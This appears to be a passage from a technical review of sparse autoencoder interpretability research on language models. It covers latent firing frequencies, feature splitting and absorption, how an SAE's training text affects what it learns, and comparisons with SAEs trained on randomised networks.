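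The version in which every feature is a manifold predicts a much narrower range of latent frequencies than real histograms show. If a feature's latents share its firings equally, each fires with a frequency proportional to $p_i/n_i$, and so to $i^{-\beta\gamma}$. In the table's dictionary of 131,072 latents, feature frequencies differ by a factor of about 250,000, but latent frequencies would differ by a factor of only eight. Real latent frequencies span several powers of ten. So if tiling uses up many latents in real SAEs, it probably does so on a minority of features.

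### Which regime fits real SAEs?

Neither exponent is known for a real language model. Michaud and colleagues' estimate of α from firing frequencies conflicts with their own definition, as explained earlier. Tiling would distort even a correct calculation, because it changes the frequencies used to estimate α. They also suggest a "highly speculative" alternative, which is to use the exponents that describe how language models improve with size as estimates of α. Published values of these exponents include 0.07 and 0.34.

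To estimate β, they trained SAEs on artificial manifolds. On the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, and β was about 0.05. This is below both borrowed values of α, so it would put SAEs in the pathological regime. With α at 0.07, the number of features would eventually grow as the width to the power 0.98, which is almost proportional, but with α at 0.34, the power would be 0.78.

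The result changed when the points' distance from the centre also varied, between 0.5 and 2. With both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, the loss then stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, which for a circle is the four-latent solution. Features in real models probably vary in strength too, so Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic and call it probably the strongest argument against pathological scaling.

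Michaud and colleagues also looked for heavy tiling in Gemma Scope, since tiling should make many decoder directions nearly parallel. In SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they saw no large group of latents with extremely similar neighbours. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one SAE they checked, which had about 262,000 latents, all those neighbours were dead over more than 250 million tokens, so the two latents in a pair were not both firing on the same manifold. Many of the live latents in these pairs responded to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold in these cases before one latent of each pair died.

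This test can detect only very fine tiling. On a circle, it takes at least 26 evenly spaced latents for neighbours to reach a cosine of 0.97. With 12, the cosine is 0.87, and with seven, one for each day of the week, it is 0.62. On manifolds with more dimensions, it takes many more latents to bring neighbours that close. The result is therefore evidence against thousands of latents on one circle, but the test would not detect a dozen latents on each of many circles, which would fit what Bhalla and colleagues found.

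In the image model Inception-v1, by contrast, a meaningful fraction of 7,680 latents had very similar neighbours. These could be duplicates, though, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage.

Overall, the measurements suggest that wider SAEs keep finding features at a steady rate. The evidence is weak because it depends mostly on whether artificial manifolds resemble real ones, and Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

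### Telling discovery from splitting

Leask and colleagues introduced SAE stitching, the closest thing to a direct test. They add a latent from a wider SAE to a narrower one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, they call the latent novel, because it supplies information that the narrower SAE lacked. If the error rises, they call it a reconstruction latent, because it duplicates information that the narrower SAE already represented, and they swap it with its counterparts in the narrower SAE.

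They applied this to eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope, with 16,384 and 32,768. In GPT-2, they went from 768 latents to 12,288 in four doublings. At each doubling, adding the novel latents raised L0, and swapping the reconstruction latents lowered it on average. Both steps reduced the error on average. Wider SAEs therefore both add new features and replace existing latents with more specific ones. Because the more specific latents fire less often, new features can fire without raising L0.

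The share of the growth that comes from discovery remains uncertain, because testing every combination of latents would take too much computation. Leask and colleagues instead classed a latent as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2, 0.4 for Gemma Scope) with every latent in the narrower SAE. On GPT-2, latents below the threshold tended to reduce the error. But a latent that combines three perpendicular latents equally has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel under the GPT-2 threshold even though it adds nothing new.

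Such combinations do seem to occur. When Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, it split a latent for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Stitching also sorts latents by their effect on reconstruction, not by how often they fire. To explain the leftward shift, one would run both SAEs on the same text and compute, for each latent *j* in the wider one,

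$$q_j=\max_i\; P(\text{narrow latent } i \text{ fires} \mid \text{wide latent } j \text{ fires})$$

If *j* is part of a split latent, $q_j$ should be close to 1, and the frequencies of the parts should sum to roughly the original latent's frequency. If *j* represents a new feature, no narrow latent should fire much more often on *j*'s tokens than on other tokens, and the narrow SAE's error should be unusually large on *j*'s tokens. The comparison with other tokens is necessary because a latent that fires on 40% of all text will fire on about 40% of *j*'s tokens by chance. To identify tiling, one would also check whether a group of latents with related firings has decoder directions that span only a few dimensions.

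Colouring the wide SAE's histogram by these classes would show how many of its rare latents come from each source. Nobody appears to have published such a histogram, but one could be made without training new SAEs by using Gemma Scope's six widths at similar L0.

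## Does a latent fire as often as its concept appears in text?

There is good evidence that more common concepts are more likely to have a latent. But a latent's firing frequency often differs noticeably from its concept's frequency in text, even when the latent looks easy to interpret.

### How common a concept must be

Templeton and colleagues tested the first claim on Claude 3 Sonnet with chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They used 100 to 200 concepts from each category, with unambiguous one-word names and widely varying frequencies. The test had these steps:

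1. Give the model a phrase that ends with the concept, and find the five latents with the largest activations on the last token.
2. Have Claude 3 Sonnet write an explanation of what each of the five responds to.
3. Have a person judge whether any explanation specifically names the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.
4. Count how often the name appears, with a space on each side, in text similar to the SAE's training data.

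The third step used a fairly strict standard. A latent would not count as a Feynman latent if its explanation were "mid-20th-century physicists, such as Richard Feynman", but it would just pass if "especially" replaced "such as".

Common concepts nearly always had a latent and very rare ones did not. In all three SAEs, a concept was more than 50% likely to have a latent once its frequency passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. For the widest SAE, with about 12 million alive latents, that threshold was a little under 1 in 12 million.

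| Latents | Alive latents | One over alive latents | Chance that a latent with this frequency fails the dead-latent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 million | about 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.006% |
| about 4 million | about 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.5% |
| about 34 million | about 12 million | 1 in 12 million | 43% |

The last column assumes that firings are independent and that the test uses 10 million tokens. In the widest SAE, a latent that fired only as often as a concept at the threshold appears in text would often count as dead.

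When Templeton and colleagues multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three SAEs roughly coincided. The threshold was also similar across the four categories. By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion alive latents to represent a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

The exact threshold is less certain than how it changes with dictionary width. The search counted the verb "lead" as the metal, so it overcounted the element. It also missed names followed by a comma and mentions in other languages, although many of Claude's latents respond to a concept in several languages. If the true frequencies were three times the counts, the threshold would be three times as high, but it would still fall as the dictionary widened.

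A model can know a concept even if the SAE has no latent for it. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the widest SAE. A combination of more general latents can also identify a concept. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and a latent for places in New York State would be enough to identify New York City.

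### Whose training text sets the threshold?

The SAEs' training text closely resembled Claude's, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other. A latent may therefore be missing because the concept appeared too rarely in the SAE's training text, or because the model represents the concept too weakly for any SAE to recover.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) offers a theory of how frequency affects the model. It assumes that a concept with training frequency $f$ has a signal of strength $f^{\beta}$, and that the model recalls the concept when this signal exceeds the interference from other concepts. If the model has $N_{\text{eff}}$ effective dimensions, the interference is about $1/\sqrt{N_{\text{eff}}}$, so recall requires

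$$f > N_{\text{eff}}^{-1/(2\beta)}$$

up to a constant factor. This threshold depends on the size of the model and not on the SAE. But Templeton and colleagues trained all three SAEs on the same layer of the same model, and the threshold for having a latent still fell about elevenfold from the narrowest to the widest. The model's own limit can't explain that fall. It could still affect which concepts get latents first.

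Training SAEs on different text while keeping the model fixed separates the two frequencies more directly. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, for the chat version of the small language model Qwen1.5 0.5B. One was trained on 400 million tokens from the Pile, which the post uses as web text, and the other on 400 million tokens of chatbot conversations.

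| SAE's training text | Explained variance on chat | L0 on chat | Explained variance on web text | L0 on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81% | 57 | 74% | 71 |
| Web text | 75% | 75 | 81% | 63 |

Each SAE reconstructed unfamiliar text worse while using more latents per token. The researchers also tried to reconstruct the direction in the model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They needed more than 32 latents from the web-trained SAE to do better than a single latent from the chat-trained SAE. They suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in web text to get their own latent. These results are good evidence that an SAE's training text affects what it learns, separately from the model's training text, although the researchers trained only one SAE on each dataset.

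Anthropic reported a similar result for Claude 3 Sonnet in September 2024. Its 34-million-latent SAE had few latents specific to biological weapons. After researchers added synthetic text on the subject to the SAE's training data, more specific latents appeared. The model already had the information that these new latents represent. The report is informal and gives no counts.

### Training on specialised text

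Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tried to get an SAE to learn latents for rare concepts without widening its dictionary. They started with an SAE for Google's Gemma 2B that had 16,384 latents and was trained on general web text. They used a small sample of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from the same web collection, then trained the SAE further on that text. For comparison, they trained another copy further on the whole collection.

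To check for rare concepts, they listed the ten tokens that each latent's decoder direction most promotes as the next token. They then grouped the tokens in physics papers by frequency and measured how many in each group appeared on at least one latent's list. At an L0 of 100, the specialised SAE covered a much larger share of the rare tokens than the comparison SAE, and many of these were physics terms.

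This supports the first claim, because the model and the width stayed the same. But a latent that promotes a rare word may not fire when the concept appears, and the test doesn't measure how often it fires.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss to give rare concepts more weight. If $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on token $i$ in a batch of $n$, the tilted loss is

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{t}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{t\mathcal{L}_i}\right)$$

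When $t$ is near zero, this is the ordinary average, and when $t$ is very large, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose 999 tokens have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5. With $t=2$, that one token gets 75% of the weight in the gradient, compared with 0.1% for an ordinary average. Muhamed and colleagues found that this improved the detection of concepts but made control over them somewhat less precise. The weighting favours tokens that the SAE reconstructs badly, which include rare concepts but may also include noise.

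In a separate test, using a specialised SAE to remove gender information from a classifier that predicts professions from biographies raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 12.5%. This suggests that the latents were useful as well as different.

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. At equal width and L0, these SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope's general SAEs. Some of the gain may come from the uniform question format rather than from rare medical concepts.

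Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, left the general SAE unchanged and trained a second one on its errors. The second SAE has 1,024 latents, about five of which fire on each token of the specialised text. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Specialised text | Explained variance, before and after | L0 on that text, before and after | L0 on general text, before and after |
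|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 → 0.716 | 47 → 52 | 50 → 51 |
| Russian | 0.455 → 0.725 | 57 → 62 | 50 → 50 |
| UN debates | 0.693 → 0.774 | 56 → 61 | 50 → 50 |

The added latents fire on average on about 1 in 200 tokens of text about their own subject, but much less often on general text. Most of the Russian latents would therefore look very rare in a histogram measured on general text, even though the model uses the directions they represent throughout Russian text.

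Koriagin and colleagues also trained the whole general SAE further on UN debates. Explained variance on the debates rose to 0.850, but on general text it fell from 0.719 to 0.515. Because the number of latents is fixed, latents for newly common concepts seem to replace latents for concepts that have become rare in the training text.

### Zipf's law as an explanation

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the threshold may be connected to Zipf's law. If the concept of rank $r$ has frequency $C/r$, and an SAE with $N$ alive latents represents the $N$ most common concepts, then the rarest concept with a latent has frequency $C/N$. This matches the observed threshold if $C$ is a little below 1.

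The match doesn't establish that the exponent is exactly 1. If it were 1.2, the threshold would fall as $N^{-1.2}$, and the rescaled curves for the narrowest and widest SAEs would be only a factor of 1.6 apart. Each curve rises gradually over a range of frequencies, so a shift of that size could be hard to see.

The explanation also doesn't account for most latent activity if L0 is close to its reported upper bound of 300. With $C=1$ and 12 million latents, the concept frequencies sum to about 17, so L0 would be about 17 if each latent fired exactly once per mention of its concept. For L0 to be higher, latents would have to fire on several tokens per mention, on weakly related text, or on things that are not named concepts.

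Training length may also explain the threshold. If a concept must appear a fixed number of times in training before an SAE learns a latent for it, then longer training lowers the threshold. Templeton and colleagues point out that the data needed to learn $N$ latents would then be proportional to $N$. The threshold for the widest SAE may therefore depend on training length as well as width. Varying training length at one width would show how much each contributes.

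### Skills with power-law frequencies

A similar threshold appears in a theory of why language models improve so predictably as they grow. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose three hypotheses:

- What a model learns consists of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
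- The frequencies with which text requires the quanta follow a power law.

If quantum $k$ helps with a fraction $p_k$ of predictions, and each helps by the same amount when needed, the avoidable loss after learning $n$ quanta is proportional to the total frequency of those still missing:

$$p_k \propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L_n-L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n}p_k \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the loss falls with model size as a power law with the same exponent, α. The overall loss curve can therefore be smooth even if models learn many separate skills, each abruptly.

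With limited data, a quantum needs some minimum number of examples, τ. In $D$ training samples, quantum $k$ appears about $Dp_k$ times, so the number learned is

$$n \propto (D/\tau)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$$

Templeton and colleagues estimate that data must grow in proportion to the number of latents, which is the limiting case where α is zero. When α is 0.083, learning ten times as many quanta would take about twelve times as much data.

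Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Small networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. Performance on each subtask improved suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

The evidence from language models is weaker. In EleutherAI's Pythia models, the loss fell with size as a power law with exponent 0.083, which implies a slope of −1.083 for the frequencies of the quanta. To estimate that slope separately, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients, on the assumption that they use the same skill. The group sizes had a slope of −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the predicted −1.083 but also with many other slopes.

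The sample is also small, since the thousandth-largest group can have at most ten tokens. And most groups involve predicting the same token, so their sizes may partly reflect the Zipf-like frequencies of words.

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that skills are separate. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law for subtasks from a model of how data form clusters, but that model suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel. Even if separate skills, or quanta, exist, a skill could involve many features and a feature could serve many skills. A power law for skills would make a power law for features more plausible, but it would not imply that an SAE's latents follow one.

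### Matching frequencies can hide errors

For the second claim, suppose a concept appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens and its latent fires on a fraction $f$. Recall, $R$, is the share of the concept's tokens on which the latent fires. Precision, $P$, is the share of the latent's firings that fall on the concept. Both $pR$ and $fP$ equal the fraction of tokens on which the concept is present and the latent fires, so

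$$\frac{f}{p} = \frac{R}{P}$$

A latent fires as often as its concept appears whenever its recall equals its precision, even if both are low. If both are 50%, for example, the frequencies match, but half of the latent's firings are wrong and it misses half of the concept's appearances.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured both quantities for an easily labeled concept, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation vector at that word's token. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that looks for one direction in the activations. Then, in each Gemma Scope SAE, they found the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's.

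No SAE's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did. In SAEs with a low L0, the latents tended to have high precision and low recall, so they fired less often than their letters appeared. They tended to fire more often than their letters appeared in SAEs with a high L0, where precision was low and recall was high. So on the same text, how often a latent for the letter S fires depends on the SAE's sparsity.

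The best L0 also varied by letter. The lowest L0 worked best for rare letters such as Z, and an L0 of about 30 to 50 worked best for some others. This fits the earlier suggestion that a single sparsity setting can make some latents fire too often and others too rarely.

### Absorption

One cause of low recall is absorption. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to represent words beginning with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", where a probe could detect from the activation vector that the word begins with S.

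Another latent, which fired on "short" and its variants, had taken over the role of the main S latent on that word. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. However, its activation on "short" was about five times the main latent's usual activation on other S words, so it added about as much of the S direction as the main latent adds on those words. When the researchers set this latent to zero, the model became much less likely to give the right first letter. After they removed the S direction from the latent's decoder, setting it to zero had no significant effect.

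Sparsity rewards this arrangement whenever one feature always accompanies another. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the direction of a general feature and $\mathbf{s}$ that of a specific feature that never appears without it. Suppose both have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular. Chanin and colleagues describe a family of solutions with a parameter δ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathbf{w}_1=\mathbf{g}-\delta\mathbf{s}, \quad \mathbf{d}_1=\mathbf{g}, \qquad \mathbf{w}_2=\mathbf{s}, \quad \mathbf{d}_2=\mathbf{s}+\delta\mathbf{g}$$

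When only the general feature is present, the first latent has activation 1. When both are present, the activations are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\mathbf{g}+(\mathbf{s}+\delta\mathbf{g})=\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the total activation falls from 2 to $2-\delta$, so an L1 penalty favours δ = 1, where the general latent does not fire whenever the specific feature is present. Weighting each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector, as in Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, still favours δ = 1, because the weighted total falls from 2 to about 1.41 there.

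Chanin and colleagues showed this in a small simulation with four features. The general feature was present on 25% of inputs and the specific feature on 5%. The SAE learned full absorption, so the general latent fired on only 20% of inputs. The pair's contribution to L0 fell from 0.30 to 0.25.

The general latent would fire on 25% of inputs until δ reached 1, when its frequency would drop to 20%. At δ = 0.9, it would fire only weakly on a fifth of those inputs, but it would still fire, so a frequency histogram would miss much of the change. This partial absorption appeared when the researchers varied the general feature's strength. With both features present, the general latent had an activation of 0.22 when its feature had strength 1, and zero when the strength was 0.75.

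Absorption can occur without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues also found it with BatchTopK, in a simulation where a general feature was active on 40% of inputs and a specific feature on 60% of those, or 24% of all inputs. If absorption were complete, the general latent would fire on only 16% of inputs, less often than the specific latent, even though the general feature is more common.

### How much absorption is there?

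To measure absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues first identified all the main latents for a letter. They kept adding latents to a classifier as long as each new one raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. Sometimes they found two main latents, such as one for capital L and one for lowercase l, which is ordinary feature splitting.

They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of these latents fired. They counted such a word as absorbed if one other latent's effect on the model's answer exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0 on their scale, and that latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

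Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE the researchers tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. The average rate was higher in SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher at lower L0. It varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers. They think their rates are probably too low, because the test misses partial absorption and absorption shared among several latents. The test also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model has moved the information about the first letter to a later token. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses this first-letter test to compare SAEs.

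An absorption rate can understate how many firings a latent loses, because the test doesn't weight words by how often they appear in ordinary text. Given the threshold that Templeton and colleagues found, common words are the most likely to have their own latents, and so perhaps the most likely to be absorbed. Suppose 1,000 words begin with S, their frequencies follow Zipf's law, and latents for the ten most common words absorb the letter. The absorption rate is 1%, but the latent for S loses 39% of its firings. If a wider dictionary has latents that do this for the 100 most common words, the loss rises to 69%, although the text contains as many S words as before.

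### Other concepts

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for missed firings without choosing concepts in advance. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 passages on which the latent fires and asked it to write ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, taken from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 1 million latents, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. People rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real examples, so poor imitation alone does not explain the failures.

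Average sensitivity fell as SAEs became wider, as expected if absorption increases with width. But sensitivity had almost no correlation with firing frequency (−0.06). Tian and colleagues needed 15 examples of each latent from 2 million tokens, so the test usually excludes latents that fire on fewer than about 7 in a million tokens. In the million-latent SAE, this and another filter excluded 79% of latents. The test can also miss absorption. New passages written to match a latent for words beginning with S would seldom include "short", so the latent could score well despite never firing on that word.

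Text labelled by part of speech lets researchers compare latent firing with grammatical categories. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) ran about 252,000 tokens of text, with every word labelled, through Llama-3-8B and an SAE with 131,072 latents. For each category, they ranked the latents by how much each helped a classifier recognise it, then counted how many top-ranked latents were needed for 95% of the category's words to activate at least one of them.

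Every category took a group of latents to represent, and the size of the group varied substantially between categories. The groups still covered their categories on new text, but they also fired on words from related categories, so their recall was high and their precision limited. By the formula above, a group like this fires more often than its category appears, whereas absorption makes a single general latent fire less often than its concept appears.

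The result may depend on the layer. Bondielli and colleagues studied layer 30, close to the model's output, while earlier research on language models found grammatical information mainly in lower layers. An SAE at a lower layer might have latents that match the categories more closely.

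## Do autoencoders trained on random networks give the same distribution?

Common concepts are more likely to have latents than rare ones, but this doesn't show that the language model has learned those concepts. The text contains common and rare words, so any network that processes it will produce common and rare patterns of activation.

Training an SAE on the activations of a network with randomised weights, using the same text, tests whether the shape of the frequency histogram reflects what the network learned. If the histogram has the same shape as one from a trained network, the shape can't be evidence of learning, because the text, the network's architecture or the SAE's own training would be enough to produce it.

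Nobody appears to have published a frequency histogram for an SAE trained on a random network. But several groups have compared such SAEs with ordinary ones in other ways, and their results suggest what the histogram might look like.

### Randomised Pythia models

The largest comparison is by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 latents for every dimension of the activation vector, with 32 active per token, and trained on 100 million tokens. Besides the ordinary trained models, they used three randomised versions:

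- The untrained version has the weights that the model had at step 0, before any training.
- The fully randomised version replaces every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance.
- The partly randomised version does the same but keeps the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and the matrix that turns its output into token scores.

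Strictly, only the untrained version has learned nothing, because the others keep at least the scale of the trained weights.

Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which an SAE should fail. They kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared. The word "small", for example, enters the model as a different vector each time, so the activations contain no consistent trace of it.

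The randomised models' reconstruction results were broadly closer to the trained model's than to the control's. The control often had much lower explained variance, and its reconstruction error tended to grow in deeper layers, whereas the error for the other versions fell.

The explanation scores were also similar. These scores measure how well a language model can tell from a latent's explanation whether the latent fires on a highlighted token, with 0.5 being chance. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control scored near chance. For the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. Training the autoencoders on a billion tokens gave similar results, as did changing their width and *k* on Pythia-160M.

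### Which tokens make a latent fire

Heap and colleagues expected the latents themselves to differ, so they measured how many different tokens each one responds to. Let $q_{iv}$ be the share of latent *i*'s total activation that falls on token *v* in its most strongly activating examples. The latent's token entropy is

$$H_i \propto -\sum_v q_{iv}\ln q_{iv}$$

It is zero if all the activation falls on a single token, and it rises as the activation spreads over more tokens.

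In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. The paper's appendix includes 16 randomly sampled latents for each version of Pythia-6.9B, two from each of eight layers. Averaging them gives the same picture:

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Explanation score | Entropy, layers 0 to 8 | Entropy, layers 12 to 28 |
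|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Untrained | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Fully randomised | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Partly randomised | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Fresh noise for each token | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Each entropy average covers only six or ten latents, but the difference in the later layers is large. In layer 24 of the fully randomised model, one latent responds to the word "vegetables", with an entropy of zero and an explanation score of 0.96. A layer 12 latent responds to "Duterte" and "commuter", apparently because both contain the token "uter". In layer 20 of the trained model, a latent responds to parts of many surnames, with an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90.

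Only the trained model had latents like the surname one, with both high entropy and a high score. In the randomised models, latents that responded to more tokens tended to have worse explanations. The average score doesn't show this difference because a latent that responds to a single token is very easy to explain.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared the latents of SAEs trained on a randomised model with those of SAEs trained on the original. The two sets were only slightly similar, and the paper attributes that similarity to simple latents, such as those for single tokens. Two SAEs trained on the original Pythia-70M were more similar to each other.

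The similar explanation scores may also be specific to language. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A word like "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, so a network that only passes words along already has sparse, interpretable activations. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, aren't necessarily rare.

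### Anthropic's shuffled model

Bricken and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2023, using their one-layer model. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix, which keeps the same values but destroys their arrangement. The SAE trained on the shuffled model had many latents for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the researchers found no sensible interpretation for them.

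People rated the latents from the trained model as more interpretable. Part of this advantage came from the rating method, which included points for sensible effects on the model's next-token predictions. The shuffled model's latents couldn't have such effects, so they scored zero on that part.

The median automated score in this experiment was higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one, although Heap and colleagues describe the scores as distinguishing the two models well. The shuffled model's latents fell into two groups. Single-token latents had very high scores, while the rest scored like ordinary neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. The trained model's latents scored higher than this second group.

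Bricken and colleagues concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. They also cited evidence from latents' effects on the model's predictions, which doesn't depend on what makes the latents fire. An SAE is trained without information about what the model does with its activations afterwards, so any sensible effect must come from the model. When Claude used explanations of latents to judge which next tokens they promote, its median accuracy was 74% for the trained model and 50%, or chance, for the shuffled one.

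They published frequency histograms for the trained model only.

### What token frequencies alone would produce

In the absence of a histogram, we can work out what to expect. The following is an argument and not a measurement.

Suppose a random network preserves the identity of each token, and the SAE learns one latent per token. Each latent would then fire as often as its token appears. Token frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, so the latents' frequencies would too, even though the network is untrained.

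This simple version can't be right for the SAEs of Heap and colleagues, because it has only one latent firing on each token and their SAEs have 32. If each token instead activated its own fixed set of 32 latents, with no overlap between sets, the Pythia models' vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would require 1.6 million latents. The SAE for Pythia-1B has 131,072, so each latent would have to respond to about 12 different tokens on average.

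One latent from the fully randomised Pythia-6.9B shows signs of such sharing. Its explanation lists "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog", and it still scores 0.92.

Sharing barely changes the frequent end of the distribution. If the token of rank *r* makes up a fraction *C*/*r* of the text, then about *C*/*p* tokens have a frequency above *p*. Each of them activates 32 latents, so the number of latents with a frequency above *p* is about

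$$N(>p) \approx \frac{32\,C}{p}$$

This is again a power law with exponent 1. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, *C* is about 0.088, so about 260 latents would fire on more than 1 token in 100, and about 2,800 on more than 1 in 1,000. The earlier Zipf curve for an SAE of this width and L0 gives about 260 and 2,600. The counts are close because both sets of frequencies follow Zipf's law and add up to 32. A Zipf-like curve for the frequent latents of a trained model, such as the one Ayonrinde fitted for GPT-2, could therefore come from the text alone.

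The top of the curve would also be flat, because the most common token would activate 32 latents, each firing on about 9% of tokens. This mechanism therefore produces few, if any, latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, so something else must explain the dense latents in trained models. A random network might still have dense latents for other reasons, such as a large constant part in its activations.

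The distributions should differ more at the rare end. If every latent in a random network responded to 12 different tokens, even the rarest latent would fire on about 1 token in 47,000. In a trained model, a latent can respond to a token only in certain contexts, as the many latents for "the" do in Bricken and colleagues' wide dictionaries, so it can fire much less often than the token appears. Gao and colleagues' histograms extend far below 1 in 47,000. But some latents in a random network might respond to a single rare token, which would extend that network's histogram to lower frequencies too.

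The argument's weakest assumption is that a latent's token determines when it fires. Heap and colleagues measured entropy only on the examples that activate a latent most strongly. Weak activations count as much towards firing frequency as strong ones, and a latent that responds most strongly to "vegetables" may also fire weakly on many other words. Random attention layers also mix in information from earlier tokens, so the same token won't always activate the same latents.

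Two experiments would test the argument. The first is to plot each latent's firing frequency against the frequency of the token that activates it most. In a random network, the points should lie near a line. In a trained network, many latents should fire less often than their token because they depend on context, and others should fire more often because they respond to a whole category of tokens. The second is to train an SAE on a random network that reads a sequence in which all tokens are equally common. If the heavy tail disappears, it came from the text.

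Some of the necessary SAEs already exist. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at step 0 and six later points in training, so histograms of their latents' firing frequencies could show how the distribution changes as a model learns. The paper computes its statistics over 20,000 token positions, and the histograms would need a much larger sample to include latents that rarely fire.

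### Can random layers preserve sparsity, or create it?

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why an SAE can sparsely describe the activations of random networks. Either the text is already sparse and the network preserves that sparsity, or the network adds sparsity of its own.

The case for preservation is simplest for a single matrix multiplication. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few features plus noise. With the features' directions as the columns of a matrix **D** and their strengths in a list **z** that is mostly zeros, the input and the result of multiplying it by a weight matrix **W** are

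$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}, \qquad \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{W}\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

Multiplying by **W** changes the feature directions from **D** to **WD** but leaves **z** the same. Each feature is therefore present on the same inputs as before, so an SAE that recovered the features perfectly would have the same firing frequencies before and after the multiplication, whether **W** is trained or random.

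Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested a small random network with two layers and a ReLU between them. They generated inputs from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features present at a time, and trained SAEs on both the inputs and the network's outputs. For comparison, they used Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation but no sparse features.

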